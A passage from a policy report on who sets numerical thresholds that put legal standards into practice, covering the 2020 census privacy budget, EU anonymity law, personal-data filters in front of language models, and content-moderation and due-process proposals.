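| Version | Epsilon | Largest change in the odds (e^ε) |
|---|---|---|
| For comparison | 1 | 2.7 times |
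| Test release, October 2019 | 6 | about 400 times |
| Test release, April 2021 | 12.2 | about 200,000 times |
| Final redistricting data, 2021 | 19.61 | about 330 million times |

The Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior officials, set the final value at 19.61 in June 2021, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. The committee was balancing complaints about accuracy against the risk to privacy, and it could not have calculated the value from the law.

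The guarantee, read literally, is now very weak. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a certain person gave a particular set of answers. In the worst case, the published data could raise the odds to about 330 to 1 in favour. The practical protection is much better, because the Bureau divides the epsilon among a vast number of counts, from the whole country down to single blocks, and each count reveals only a little. But differential privacy is supposed to limit the worst case, and the actual risk at an epsilon of 19.61 has to be estimated by testing attacks, much as it does with 0.09.

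Alabama sued in March 2021, arguing that the noise would give it false figures for redistricting. In June a panel of three federal judges refused to stop the Bureau, partly because any harm was still speculative before the data came out. Alabama dropped the case that September, so no court decided whether the noise was lawful or the epsilon was reasonable.

The decision covered only the 2020 census, so the Bureau needs a new one for 2030. In September 2025, Republican groups in Florida sued to stop it from using differential privacy again. If the Bureau returned to swapping, it would still have to choose a number, because it would have to decide how many households to swap. It kept that rate secret in 2010, but it published the 2020 epsilon of 19.61, so anyone can criticise that choice.

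### "Insignificant" in the EU

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. A person is identifiable if they could be identified by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account factors including cost and time. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about IP addresses, the Court of Justice held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal or takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification appears "insignificant".

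A model trained on personal data can sometimes repeat it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this risk in Opinion 28/2024. The opinion treats a model as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data from the model, and that a user could obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Developers can support a claim of anonymity with evidence such as the results of simulated attacks. The board set no maximum success rate for these attacks and left regulators to judge each model separately.

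The 1/k formula is of little use here, because a model does not store people as rows that one can count. A developer could test the model with prompts instead. If 1,000 random prompts reveal nobody's data, the true rate is probably below 0.3% per prompt (with 95% confidence). But a popular model could answer 100 million prompts a day, and even at a rate of one in a million it would reveal personal data 100 times a day. A number would therefore mean little unless the board also decided whether to count the risk per prompt, per person or over the model's lifetime.

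In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people behind them, even if another holder can identify them. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Only the board could match the codes to people. Because the board could identify the writers, it had to decide from its own position at the time of collection whether to tell them that Deloitte would receive their comments.

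The ruling brings EU law closer to HIPAA's "anticipated recipient" test. A company could share coded data containing small groups with one well-guarded laboratory and argue that the data are anonymous in that laboratory's hands, but it could not put the same file on a public website, where anyone might obtain it.

Under the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR, which still appears to be pending, information would similarly not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation could. The Commission would also gain the power to specify when coded data stop being personal for certain recipients, which could include setting a numerical threshold. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject the new definition because they thought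 it would narrow people's protection.

No EU court or data protection authority appears to have defined "insignificant" numerically. Among EU bodies, the European Medicines Agency has come closest. In its guidance on clinical trial reports, it accepts data as "fully anonymised" if the risk of identification is below the chosen threshold, but this guidance does not bind data protection authorities.

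Bernier and Knoppers (2021) argue in *Biomedical Data Identifiability in Canada and the European Union* that both legal systems should adopt maximum risk thresholds, so that people can measure whether data are anonymous instead of arguing over the law's wording. Researchers would get a clear answer, and regulators could check a company's calculations. The objection, which HHS made in 2012, is that the same data carry different risks depending on who holds them. Legislators could address this by specifying the attacker and the reference population along with the threshold. Otherwise two companies could both report a risk of 0.09 and give their patients very different protection.

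## Filters that block or redact personal data in AI products

A company that sends its customers' messages to a language model has a fraction of a second to check each one, whereas a hospital that publishes patient records can spend weeks estimating the risk that someone could identify a patient. The company therefore runs a filter, a program that looks for names, phone numbers and other personal data before the text reaches the model, another company or a log.

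The GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose for which it is processed. An engineer who implements this requirement with a filter must choose which types of data it detects, the score at which it flags an item, and what happens to flagged items.

### One message through a filter

Suppose a customer writes to a bank's chatbot: "I'm Priya Raman. Please call 212-555-0147 about account 4417093826." The bank uses Presidio, a free toolkit that Microsoft developed. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) has used Presidio for clients that send text to language models, but warns that it "isn't foolproof".

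Presidio finds names with a trained language model, which relies on grammar and context. It finds phone and account numbers mostly by matching patterns of digits, which can be very loose. *U.S. bank account number*, a definition in a separate Microsoft product, accepts any 6 to 17 consecutive digits, with no check digit to verify, so it also matches order numbers of that length and dates written like 20261205. The product therefore reports medium confidence only if a related keyword appears within 300 characters.

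Presidio also raises an item's score when a relevant word appears nearby. By default, it adds 0.35, then raises the result to 0.4 if it is still lower. In an example from Microsoft, the ZIP code 90210 scores 0.01 by itself but 0.4 in the sentence "My zip code is 90210". The table applies the same rule to the bank customer's message, with invented starting scores.

| Item | Starting score | Nearby word | Final score | Cutoff 0.35 | Cutoff 0.6 |
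|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya Raman | 0.85 | None | 0.85 | Caught | Caught |
| 212-555-0147 | 0.40 | "call" | 0.75 | Caught | Caught |
| 4417093826 | 0.05 | "account" | 0.40 | Caught | Missed |

At a cutoff of 0.6, the filter hides the customer's name but not the account number. If the customer had written only "it's 4417093826", the number's score would have stayed at 0.05. A cutoff low enough to hide that number would also hide most order numbers.

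A small programming error can have the same effect as a higher cutoff. Until March 2024, the words "bank" and "check" did not raise the score of a US account number in Presidio, because a missing comma had joined them into one word. usr-ein (2024) corrected this in *Fix bug where "bank" and "check" wouldn't work for US_BANK_NUMBER recognizer*. After the fix, the filter began to catch numbers it had previously missed, even though customers' thresholds stayed the same.

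Presidio's scores are weights that each recogniser assigns by its own rules, as Stantchev (2026) points out in *Hardening x402*, so a score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% probability. The expected-cost formula therefore can't supply a cutoff until someone has measured how often items with a given score are personal data.

### Mask, replace or block

Once an item passes the threshold, the filter can act in several ways.

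| Action | What the language model receives |
|---|---|
| Allow | The original message |
| Mask | "I'm [NAME-1]. Please call [PHONE-1] about account [ACCOUNT-1]." |
| Replace | "I'm Anna Cole. Please call 212-555-0199 about account 1000000001." |
| Block | Nothing |

Masking a customer's account number hides it, but the bank's chatbot can no longer look up the account. Replacing the real details with invented ones keeps the sentence natural, and the bank can restore the real details in the reply if it keeps a table linking the two, though that table also needs protection. Blocking the message is the most cautious option, but the customer gets no help and may retype the number with spaces to get past the filter.

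Some products can also redact only the stored copy. Bifrost, a gateway between applications and language models, has separate settings for redacting live text and redacting only logs. With the second setting, the model receives the unredacted text even though the logs show only the redacted version.

Companies often choose a different action for each type of data, so a filter can detect an item but handle it wrongly because it mislabels it. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a German sentence containing a credit card number, which one detector labelled a tax number and another labelled a phone number. If a company blocks tax numbers but only monitors phone numbers, the first label would stop the message and the second would let the card number through.

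### What customers can set

Presidio's threshold ranges from 0 to 1. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*, the default is 0, which returns every candidate, however weak. Developers can change the threshold for the whole system or a single request, and list words the filter should always leave alone.

Google's detector rates each possible match on a five-level scale, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and discards those below the customer's chosen minimum, as Google Cloud's *Match likelihood* explains. The rating depends on how many signs of a match the detector finds. In an example from Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Loss Prevention (DLP) V2 API*, text containing "@" and ".com" is more likely to be an email address than text containing only "@".

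Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for applications built on language models, also uses a probabilistic model. But customers choose only which types of data to detect, any patterns of their own, and whether to block or mask what is found, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. AWS's *GuardrailSensitiveInformationPolicy* lists data types and patterns but no score threshold. Amazon has presumably set a threshold, but customers can't see or adjust it.

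Other companies build these detectors into their products and often choose new defaults. NVIDIA uses Presidio in its guardrails for language models, deepset uses it in its Haystack toolkit for searching documents, and CodeRabbit uses it in a service that reviews code. ALTR's *Google DLP Conditions* describes a data security product that uses Google's detector.

| Product | Detector | Default threshold |
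|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Its own | 0 |
| NVIDIA's guardrails | Presidio | 0.2 |
| Haystack | Presidio | 0.35 |
| CodeRabbit | Presidio | 0.35 |
| Google Cloud | Its own | "Possible" |
| ALTR | Google's | "Likely" |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Its own | Not a customer setting |

All the default Presidio thresholds in the table are low enough to catch the account number in the bank example, which scored 0.40. But the list of data types can matter more than the threshold. CodeRabbit would miss the account number because its default file lists only credit cards, US Social Security numbers, cryptocurrency addresses and phone numbers.

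The tools also differ in what they record. Presidio does not log its decisions by default. When a developer turns logging on, the log includes candidates that the threshold then removes, which would help someone looking for near misses. But it also includes the software's analysis of the message, so it can contain personal data. AWS's *GuardrailPiiEntityFilter* lists the action, the match and the type of data for each item that Bedrock's filter finds, but no score.

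Concerns about logging can determine whether masking counts as compliant. The monitoring company Datadog's rule *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Sensitive Information filter enabled* requires customers to block highly sensitive data, because masking might still leave it in a log. A similar check, Prowler's *Amazon Bedrock guardrail blocks or masks sensitive information*, accepts either blocking or masking. A company that masks Social Security numbers would therefore pass Prowler's check but fail Datadog's.

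### When a default becomes a policy

A company that leaves Haystack's threshold at 0.35 lets a software vendor decide how certain the filter must be before it protects someone's data. CodeRabbit makes this especially easy by writing a configuration file for customers who turn on Presidio without supplying one. Vendors do encourage customers to choose their own settings. In its documentation, deepset suggests a higher threshold, such as 0.7, for customers who need confidence in each detection, and a lower one for those more worried about missing something. The vendors' documentation has no figures on how many customers change the defaults, so it is unclear how often a default becomes a company's policy.

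Sometimes the threshold a customer sets has no effect. Kymi808 (2026) reported in *Make mask_sensitive_data honor configured score_threshold* that the masking function in NVIDIA's guardrails always used 0.4. A company that chose 0.2 would have left items scoring 0.3 unmasked, even though its configuration file indicated that they were masked.

Changing the default threshold may make little difference. Stantchev tested Presidio on 2,000 synthetic payment records of the kind that AI agents send when they pay for web services. The records contained 875 names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the combined score for precision and recall only from 0.899 to 0.898. Most patterns had a fixed confidence score of 0.85, so no threshold in that range affected them.

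That result depends on the types of data in the test. The test included credit card numbers and international bank account numbers, which have distinctive formats. It did not include plain account numbers like the one in the bank example, whose score depends on a nearby word. Moving the threshold from 0.35 to 0.6 could completely change the result for plain account numbers.

### Tests of recall and over-redaction

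In Stantchev's test, Presidio found every email address, credit card number and Social Security number, and 97% of phone numbers, but only 55% of names. Many of the names were in web addresses, in forms such as "john-smith", without the capital letters or surrounding sentence that help a language model identify a name. Lowering the threshold doesn't recover a name that the recogniser never marked as a possible match.

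Hsu and Berlin of Cisco found that thresholds mattered much more for some other detectors. They set each detector's threshold separately for each type of data, so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured recall on a multilingual set of synthetic messages and repeated the test with limits of 0.25% and 0.5%.

| Recall at each limit on wrong flags | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
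|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, Cisco's detector | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Phone numbers, Cisco's detector | 90.4% | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Tax numbers, Cisco's detector | 85.4% | 89.9% | 95.3% |
| Credit cards, Fastino's detector | 56.8% | 70.6% | 81.5% |
| Credit cards, NVIDIA's detector | 68.5% | 70.5% | 70.7% |

Phone numbers are rare in ordinary conversation, so even a 0.5% limit on false positives can allow more wrong flags than right ones. By Cisco's labels, they appeared in 0.41% of the real conversations, or 4,100 in a million. If the recall in the table also held for those conversations, a detector at the 0.1% limit would find about 3,700 of the 4,100 and wrongly flag up to 1,000 others. At 0.5%, it would find about 360 more but could wrongly flag another 4,000. The looser limit would make sense only for a company that considers a missed phone number at least 11 times as bad as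 a needless redaction.

Recall also depends on what the testers count as personal data. Cisco's detector found 92% of Social Security numbers when its output was scored against labels that Hsu and Berlin had generated with a language model, but only 24% when the same output was scored against the dataset's original labels. The original labels included many numbers whose context gave no clue to their meaning. For example, "YV9022888" was labeled as a passport number in a sentence that only reminded someone to bring it. Cisco had trained its detector on labels written to its own definition, which gave it an advantage in the first comparison. When two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed cases in this dataset, they chose Cisco's labels about 70% of the time.

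A company could reasonably prefer either definition, because a number on its own might be harmless or might be a customer's answer to the chatbot's question, "What is your passport number?"

OpenAI tested how much nearby clues in the text affect Privacy Filter, its free detector of personal data. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter found 92% of phone numbers when a clue came just before the number, 57% when it came just after, and 32% when there was no clue. The filter found only 41% of addresses even when a clue came first.

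Detection rates on real documents vary by vendor. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four tools on 1,773 hand-labelled scanned documents. Presidio recognised 97% of the documents containing Social Security numbers, Google 93%, Amazon 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. Seven of the eleven types of sensitive information in the study were undetectable by any of the tools, so the researchers labelled the documents by hand.

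*REDACT* (2026), a test in 25 languages, found that rule-based detection was weakest on highly sensitive data and on information that the text did not state word for word. A filter can reach high recall by redacting too much. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio removed email addresses from medical and legal text without error, but it reached nearly perfect recall on some other types of data only by removing a lot of harmless text.

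### Whose names the filters miss

Names are hard to detect partly because the training data represents some naming traditions much better than others. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) inserted names into customer service messages and ran the messages through three ready-made masking systems. All three had error rates that differed significantly between groups, with the highest rates for names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people.

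*In the Name of Fairness* (2023) found a similar gap in tools that remove names from medical records. On average, the tools recognised less popular names associated with white people better than more popular names associated with Asian people, so rarity alone doesn't explain the gap.

Both studies predate the newest detectors, but de Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may still miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions. If it does, a single threshold can protect some people much less than others, and average recall will not show the difference. Lowering the threshold would help people whose names receive low scores, but not those whose names the model never recognises as names. Protecting them requires better training data or a separate list, such as the clinic's own register of patients.

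### A clinic and a newspaper archive

Suppose a clinic uses an outside language model to summarise doctors' notes, and a newspaper uses one to answer readers' questions about its old articles. Both use the same personal data detector and have adjusted its scores to represent probabilities.

A clinic considers a leaked patient name 19 times as bad as a needless redaction, so it sets its probability cutoff for redacting names at 0.05. A newspaper considers hiding a public figure's name twice as bad as showing a private person's name that it has already printed, so it sets its cutoff at 0.67.

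| Text | Score as a private name | Clinic (0.05) | Newspaper (0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria Lopez" | 0.90 | Replaces it | Masks it |
| "Mayor Chen" | 0.40 | Replaces it | Leaves it |
| "Parkinson" | 0.10 | Replaces it | Leaves it |

The clinic doesn't need real names to summarise symptoms, so a low cutoff fits its duty to use only necessary data. But "Parkinson" may be a diagnosis rather than a surname, and a summary without it could mislead a doctor. The clinic can reduce the harm by replacing each name with a code and restoring it when the summary comes back. It could also exempt medical terms from redaction, but that would expose a patient whose surname is Parkinson. Blocking every note that contains a name would make the service nearly useless.

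The newspaper needs names because readers search for them. Its cutoff for names would still hide Maria Lopez, who might be a crime victim or the winner of a local election, so an editor should check such cases. Readers rarely need account numbers, so the newspaper could use a much lower cutoff for those and mask them automatically.

Published tests can't settle either cutoff, because they define personal data differently. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the detector of that name on many kinds of text. On synthetic medical consultations, its recall was 82%, but its precision (the share of redactions that were correct) was only 32%. On news stories, recall was 53% and precision was 61%. The medical test counted only the writer's own details as personal, so hiding a relative's name counted as a mistake. The news test counted organisations and places, which Privacy Filter doesn't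 try to hide. When de Bourcy and colleagues trained the detector on a tenth of the training examples from the medical and legal collection that the consultations came from, its precision on that collection rose from 41% to 96%, mostly because it had learned the collection's definition of personal data.

### Who notices a mistake

If the clinic's filter misses a name, the summary still looks normal. The patient might learn of the leak months later, when the outside company has a data breach, or might never learn of it.

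Needless masking can be just as hard to notice. If the newspaper masks a councillor's name, a search for that name won't find the article, and the reader will probably conclude that the paper never covered the story. But a customer whose message is blocked knows at once and may complain, so complaints will mostly concern excessive blocking, just as appeals on social media mostly concern wrongful removals.

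Developers often treat over-redaction as less serious than missing personal data. *ASIRF* (2026), which presents a redaction system, describes a missed item as a severe compliance failure and a false positive as mild. Stantchev makes a similar argument about payments, which still go through if the filter masks a harmless word. This view seems right for a payment record, but not for a diagnosis or a newspaper archive. According to the model card for Privacy Filter, both errors can be harmful in medical, legal and government work.

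### What an auditor would need

An auditor would need a labelled test set drawn from the company's own messages, with separate results for each type of data and for names from different groups. The set should also contain harmless text that the filter should keep. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) offers two simple measures, the share of personal data that a filter catches and the share of business terms that it keeps.

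The company should also keep a dated record of the software version, the threshold, the types of data and the action for each type. The version matters because the same threshold in Presidio caught different numbers before and after the missing comma was corrected. The reported fault in NVIDIA's guardrails is a reason to test the running system as well as read its configuration file.

Under the European Commission's Digital Markets Act requirements for an anonymised set of search queries, Google's parent company, Alphabet, must submit its detectors, the types of data they look for and each one's likelihood threshold. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) quotes this requirement and calculates, from its own model of the risk, that a detector would need a recall of at least 88.14% for queries with one identifier. If a query contained two identifiers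 and the detector's misses were independent, it would need a recall of about 94% for each to have the same chance of catching both.

Finally, the auditor would need samples of the text the filter let through, because a log of redactions doesn't include what the filter missed. As with the posts a platform misses, a random sample would contain few mistakes, so the auditor should sample more heavily from messages with candidates just below the threshold. But Presidio discards those candidates unless someone has turned on its decision log. Keeping such samples means storing personal data the filter was supposed to remove, so the company would have to restrict access to them and delete them after the audit.

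## Who set the numbers, and who should

A parliament, several regulators and a committee of census officials chose some of the numbers in the previous sections. Companies and their software suppliers chose the rest. The first table compares ten cases by the rule's wording, the resulting number and who chose it.

| Case | Legal or policy words | Number | Who chose it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
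| US hiring and lending | No unjustified adverse impact | 0.80 for hiring, often 0.90 for lending | A Californian panel, then federal agencies; lenders | 0.80 is; lenders' own thresholds are mostly internal |
| SCHUFA scores | Obligations "likely to be met" | Each lender's cutoff | The lender | No |
| Meta's wartime comments | No hostile speech | 80%, then 40% and 25% | Meta's managers | Only through the press |
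| Meta's advertisers | No fraud | 95% | Meta | Only through the press |
| German upload filters | No disproportionate blocking | 15 seconds, 160 characters | Parliament | Yes |
| UK Online Safety Act | "Appropriate balance", "highly effective" | Each company's cutoff | The company | No |
| EU moderation reports | "Indicators of the accuracy" | No minimum accuracy | Nobody; platforms set their own thresholds | Error rates only |
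| Clinical trial reports | No "serious possibility" of identification | 0.09 | Drug regulators | Yes |
| 2020 US census | No identifiable answers | Epsilon of 19.61 | A committee of officials | Yes |
| Personal data filters | "Limited to what is necessary" | Often a default, such as 0.35 | The software vendor or its customer | Many defaults are; customers' settings usually aren't |

The second table covers what happened to each number afterwards.

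| Case | Who can check it | Who can challenge it | What has changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hiring and lending | Anyone with the selection figures | Applicants and agencies, in court | Nothing yet, though the EEOC plans to drop 0.80 |
| SCHUFA scores | The lender, or a court that demands it | Refused applicants, one at a time | Unknown |
| Meta's wartime comments | Meta | Users, one comment at a time | A surge in hostile comments |
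| Meta's advertisers | Meta | Governments and consumer groups, indirectly | No known change |
| German upload filters | Anyone with a clock | Users and rightholders, one upload at a time | Nothing since 2021 |
| UK Online Safety Act | The company and Ofcom | Ofcom | Unknown |
| EU moderation reports | Auditors and vetted researchers, in part | Users, one post at a time | The platforms' own decisions |
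| Clinical trial reports | Regulators, and anyone who has the data | Companies, by justifying another figure | Nothing since regulators adopted it |
| 2020 US census | Researchers, using test releases | States and other users of the data | Complaints about accuracy |
| Personal data filters | The company running the filter | Usually nobody outside the company | Customers' choices and programming errors |

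### Are public numbers cruder and easier to contest?

Several of the public numbers are crude. The four-fifths ratio depends heavily on how many applicants a firm accepts, the 15-second limit is the same for a quotation and a copied chorus, and the 0.09 threshold is the same for eye drops and HIV drugs. Secret numbers can be crude too. Meta's limit of eight strikes was the same whether a small advertiser had run ten ads or 10,000. The census epsilon is public but not crude, because officials divided it among a vast number of separate counts. Numbers seem to be crude when the people who set them want others to apply them without a computer or an expert, as California's staff did when they worked out hiring ratios by hand.

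Public numbers attract more detailed criticism. A music industry association and a civil liberties group could both use examples to criticize Germany's limits, whereas nobody outside Meta could object to its 25% cutoff until a newspaper printed it. But criticism has rarely changed a public number. The four-fifths rule has lasted since 1978, while Meta lowered its secret cutoff twice soon after the attack on Israel.

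The census is the exception. The Bureau raised epsilon in stages after users complained that the test data were too inaccurate. These users could measure how much the noise harmed their work, but the people whose privacy it protected had no comparable way to see what they would lose as epsilon rose. Publishing a number therefore helps some affected people much more than others.

### Do companies follow cost and legal exposure?

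Meta's treatment of fraudulent advertisers fits this theory well. The company limited how much revenue staff could give up when acting against them, and it hurried to verify advertisers in Taiwan after calculating that the fines would exceed its profit there.

The theory explains other cases less well. After pressure from advocates and senators, Upstart agreed to look for fairer models whenever its ratio fell below 0.90, though no law required this. Cost also mattered, since Upstart planned to save its more expensive search method for ratios below 0.80. And a company that keeps the vendor's default setting for a personal data filter may never have compared any costs.

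Cost and legal exposure better explain why a company changes a threshold than why it picked a particular figure. The documents about Meta's advertisers give reasons for the company's reluctance to ban them, but no reason to prefer 95% to 90%. The public evidence is also skewed, because companies' internal reasoning mostly comes out through leaks, and reporters look for documents that embarrass someone.

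### How one platform read German law

Before anyone sets a threshold, somebody has to decide which examples count as illegal. Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues (2024) examined those decisions in *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany*. An unnamed, medium-sized German forum gave them almost 2.9 million posts from January to April 2019, along with its moderators' reasons for deleting some of them. The moderators were paid staff and community volunteers, so the study tests the human judgments that a classifier would learn from.

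The researchers drew 800 posts at random from all the forum's posts and another 800 from the deleted ones. Two advanced law students classified each post independently, without knowing what the moderators had done or that one sample consisted of deleted posts. Three senior colleagues helped settle disagreements.

The students needed a threshold of their own. For criminal offences, they asked whether a conviction was more likely than an acquittal, which is the test German prosecutors use to decide whether to bring charges. This is a cutoff of about 50%. For private claims, such as breach of contract, they required an "overwhelming probability". With a stricter standard for crimes, they would have found fewer illegal posts.

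Moderators had marked 29 of the 800 deleted posts as deleted for "legal" reasons. The researchers agreed about three of them, all concerning the sale or promotion of illegal drugs. They found no reason in the law or the forum's terms of service for deleting 21 of the 29, including advice on buying a computer. They also found 28 illegal posts that the moderators had deleted for other reasons.

| Test | Result |
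|---|---|
| Deletions marked "legal" that were illegal | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| Illegal posts among the deletions that moderators had marked "legal" | 3 of 31 (10%) |
| All deletions that the law or the terms justified | 166 of 800 (21%) |
| Rule-breaking posts in the general sample that moderators had deleted | 13 of 46 (28%) |

The last two rows are the moderators' precision and recall, measured against the law and the terms together. In the general sample, the researchers considered seven posts illegal, and five of those were still online.

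A model trained on this forum's "legal" labels would learn a category that was 90% wrong, and no choice of cutoff could fix that. Moderators had recorded a reason other than "legal" for removing 28 of the 31 illegal posts in the deleted sample. This makes little difference to people reading the forum, but it makes the recorded reasons nearly useless to a regulator who wants to know how a platform applies the law.

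The 10% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 29 cases, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Some deletions that look absurd may have an innocent explanation, such as spam or replies that disappeared along with an offending post, although the researchers could check the surrounding conversation in most cases where they needed it. The standard of comparison was the judgment of two students and their supervisors. The students agreed on legality in more than 92% of cases in each sample, but for most of the seven illegal posts in the general sample they gave different reasons.

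Wagner and colleagues recommend giving moderators better legal training and more time. Their students spent between five seconds and 53 minutes on each post that needed no extra context, while moderators at one of Facebook's contractors had about 30 seconds. These results come from one forum in 2019 and don't show how well larger platforms interpret the law today.

Officials can encourage bad interpretations by measuring the wrong thing. In 2016 the European Commission made an informal agreement with technology companies on removing hate speech. According to *Why There Is No Due Process Online* (2019), the Commission treated it as progress when companies removed a larger share of the content reported to them, without checking whether the complaints were correct. A company could have scored perfectly on this measure by deleting everything reported.

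### Appealing a decision and challenging a setting

Suppose a filter wrongly removes 1,000 permitted posts a day. Fifty of the writers appeal, and the platform restores all 50 posts. The next day the filter will wrongly remove about 1,000 more, because nobody has changed the threshold. The Oversight Board's ruling on the Al-Shifa video likewise did not change Meta's thresholds.

A platform could use successful appeals to adjust its cutoff. But these appeals mostly reveal wrongful removals, so engineers who relied on them alone would keep raising the cutoff.

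Many people harmed when a classifier misses a case have no decision to appeal. When Meta's system gives a fraudster a score of 94% and lets the ad run, nobody notifies the pensioner who later loses money to it. People who want to challenge the threshold generally need a body that can act for a group, such as a regulator, an attorney general or the users' associations that can sue under Germany's copyright act.

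Individual cases can still change the law around a cutoff. OQ's complaint about one refused loan led to an EU-wide ruling on credit scoring and then to a new German statute, but it did not make any lender publish or move its cutoff.

Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that regulators should examine moderation systems rather than punish platforms for single mistakes. A platform gains almost nothing from any one post, so if it can be fined for leaving an illegal post up, it will delete whatever looks risky. Isolated errors are also poor evidence, since a platform with billions of posts will always have examples of both excessive and inadequate removal. On Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show*, Douek described a similar frustration with reading endless stories about individual decisions.

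The argument about incentives is persuasive for ordinary posts but much weaker for advertisements. Meta earns money from each ad it shows, so it already has a reason to leave doubtful ones up, and a fine for each scam gives it a reason to take them down. Taiwan's fines may have made Meta reject some honest advertisers too, but the published figures don't show how many.

### A right to test the system

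*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a way for people to gather evidence about automated decisions without going to court. An applicant who knows that her score was 0.42 and the cutoff was 0.60 still can't tell whether the system treated her properly. Under the proposal, she would have 30 days after a rejection to request access to a test version of the system. She could then submit up to 50 altered applications and see their scores, while the company kept the model secret.

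In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old engineer changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference before an independent adjudicator. The difference gives the applicant something specific to argue about, but it does not prove age discrimination, because an employer might have a legitimate reason to care about recent training.

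Any of four results would create grounds for an appeal:

- The altered application changes a rejection into an acceptance, or the reverse.
- It moves the applicant's rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- The applicant was within 10 points of the cutoff, and it moves the rank by more than 5 points.
- At least three alterations show a pattern consistent with known discrimination.

The proposal therefore needs its own thresholds. Stewart chose 15 points partly because it would noticeably change someone's competitive position, and partly to keep the number of appeals manageable. About 40% of alterations would trigger a review at 10 points and about 8% at 20, but Stewart doesn't say which systems produced these figures. Stewart calls the thresholds adjustable and suggests stricter ones for jobs than for content moderation.

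A fixed number of percentile points also affects applicants unequally. If scores follow a bell curve, moving from the 35th to the 50th percentile takes a rise of about 0.4 standard deviations. Moving from the 1st to the 16th takes about 1.3, so an applicant near the bottom would need a change more than three times as large.

A more serious problem with the 5-point trigger is that harmless rewording can set it off. Stewart estimates, from informal tests, that equivalent wordings typically shift a rank by 2 to 5 points. If this random variation had a standard deviation of 4 points, about a fifth of harmless alterations would exceed the trigger. An applicant near the cutoff who tried ten of them would very probably find grounds for an appeal, even if the system had no bias. The 15-point trigger is high enough to avoid this.

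To show that evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among those with a result, challengers won 101 of the 109 cases in which they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, but only one of the 11 in which they had none. The paper gives slightly different totals elsewhere. The quality of the explanation challengers had received made no visible difference to the outcome.

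The contrast is too large to be a good estimate of what access would achieve. Lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, as Stewart acknowledges. The search also included settlements and formal findings by regulators, which are successes by definition and usually involve an agency with power to demand documents. One person coded all the cases. Stewart presents the result as a description of where challenges fail and argues for the new right on grounds of fairness. That is reasonable, since a person shouldn't have to sue to find out whether a company misread her income.

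In six cases against platforms, the challengers had full access and still lost because of Section 230. The right would also do nothing for people harmed by a false negative, because it applies only after an adverse decision. Someone could use it to show that an address has a strange effect on a credit model's output, but could hardly use it to show that a lender's cutoff is too strict for everyone. Stewart accepts that the proposal covers only individual challenges.

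### Rules made by programmers

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues against leaving such choices to whoever writes the software. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed binding rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it. When programmers turn an existing rule into code, they have to interpret it, and some interpretations amount to new rules that apply to thousands of people. The public hasn't seen these rules, and nobody has given the programmers authority to make them.

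Colorado's benefits system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. It also subjected breast cancer patients to income and asset limits that federal and state law did not allow. The system kept no record of the rules behind each decision, so the people affected had trouble proving that the software was at fault.

A case Citron cites in a footnote, *Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture* (1996), is an even closer parallel to choosing a threshold. The department had interpreted one of its regulations as requiring an eight-foot fence around dangerous animals. A federal appeals court struck the requirement down because the regulation did not imply that height. The department could choose a number, but it had to ask for public comment first. By the same reasoning, an agency that turns "reasonable" into a threshold of 0.7 has probably made a new rule.

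Citron recommends that agencies publish their source code, test it on difficult cases written by independent experts, and set up review boards where affected people can comment on a system's design. She would keep software out of decisions that call for discretion. She also suggests that agencies avoid automating policies that never went through public rulemaking.

Citron accepts that agencies can't hold a public consultation on every line of code, and reserves the procedure for interpretations that go beyond what the original rule can support. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that the wrong rules in benefits systems were more often due to error or inattention. Testing is a better remedy for those mistakes than public comment, but a threshold of 0.7 can work exactly as its programmer intended and still be the wrong choice.

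Her argument is harder to apply to companies. No law of administrative procedure binds Meta or SCHUFA, and people disagree about whether a private firm needs public permission to set its own standards. The case for some public procedure is strongest when a company is carrying out a legal duty, as with copyright filters, because the legislature has made it partly responsible for applying the law. The case is weaker when a forum sets its own rules on politeness.

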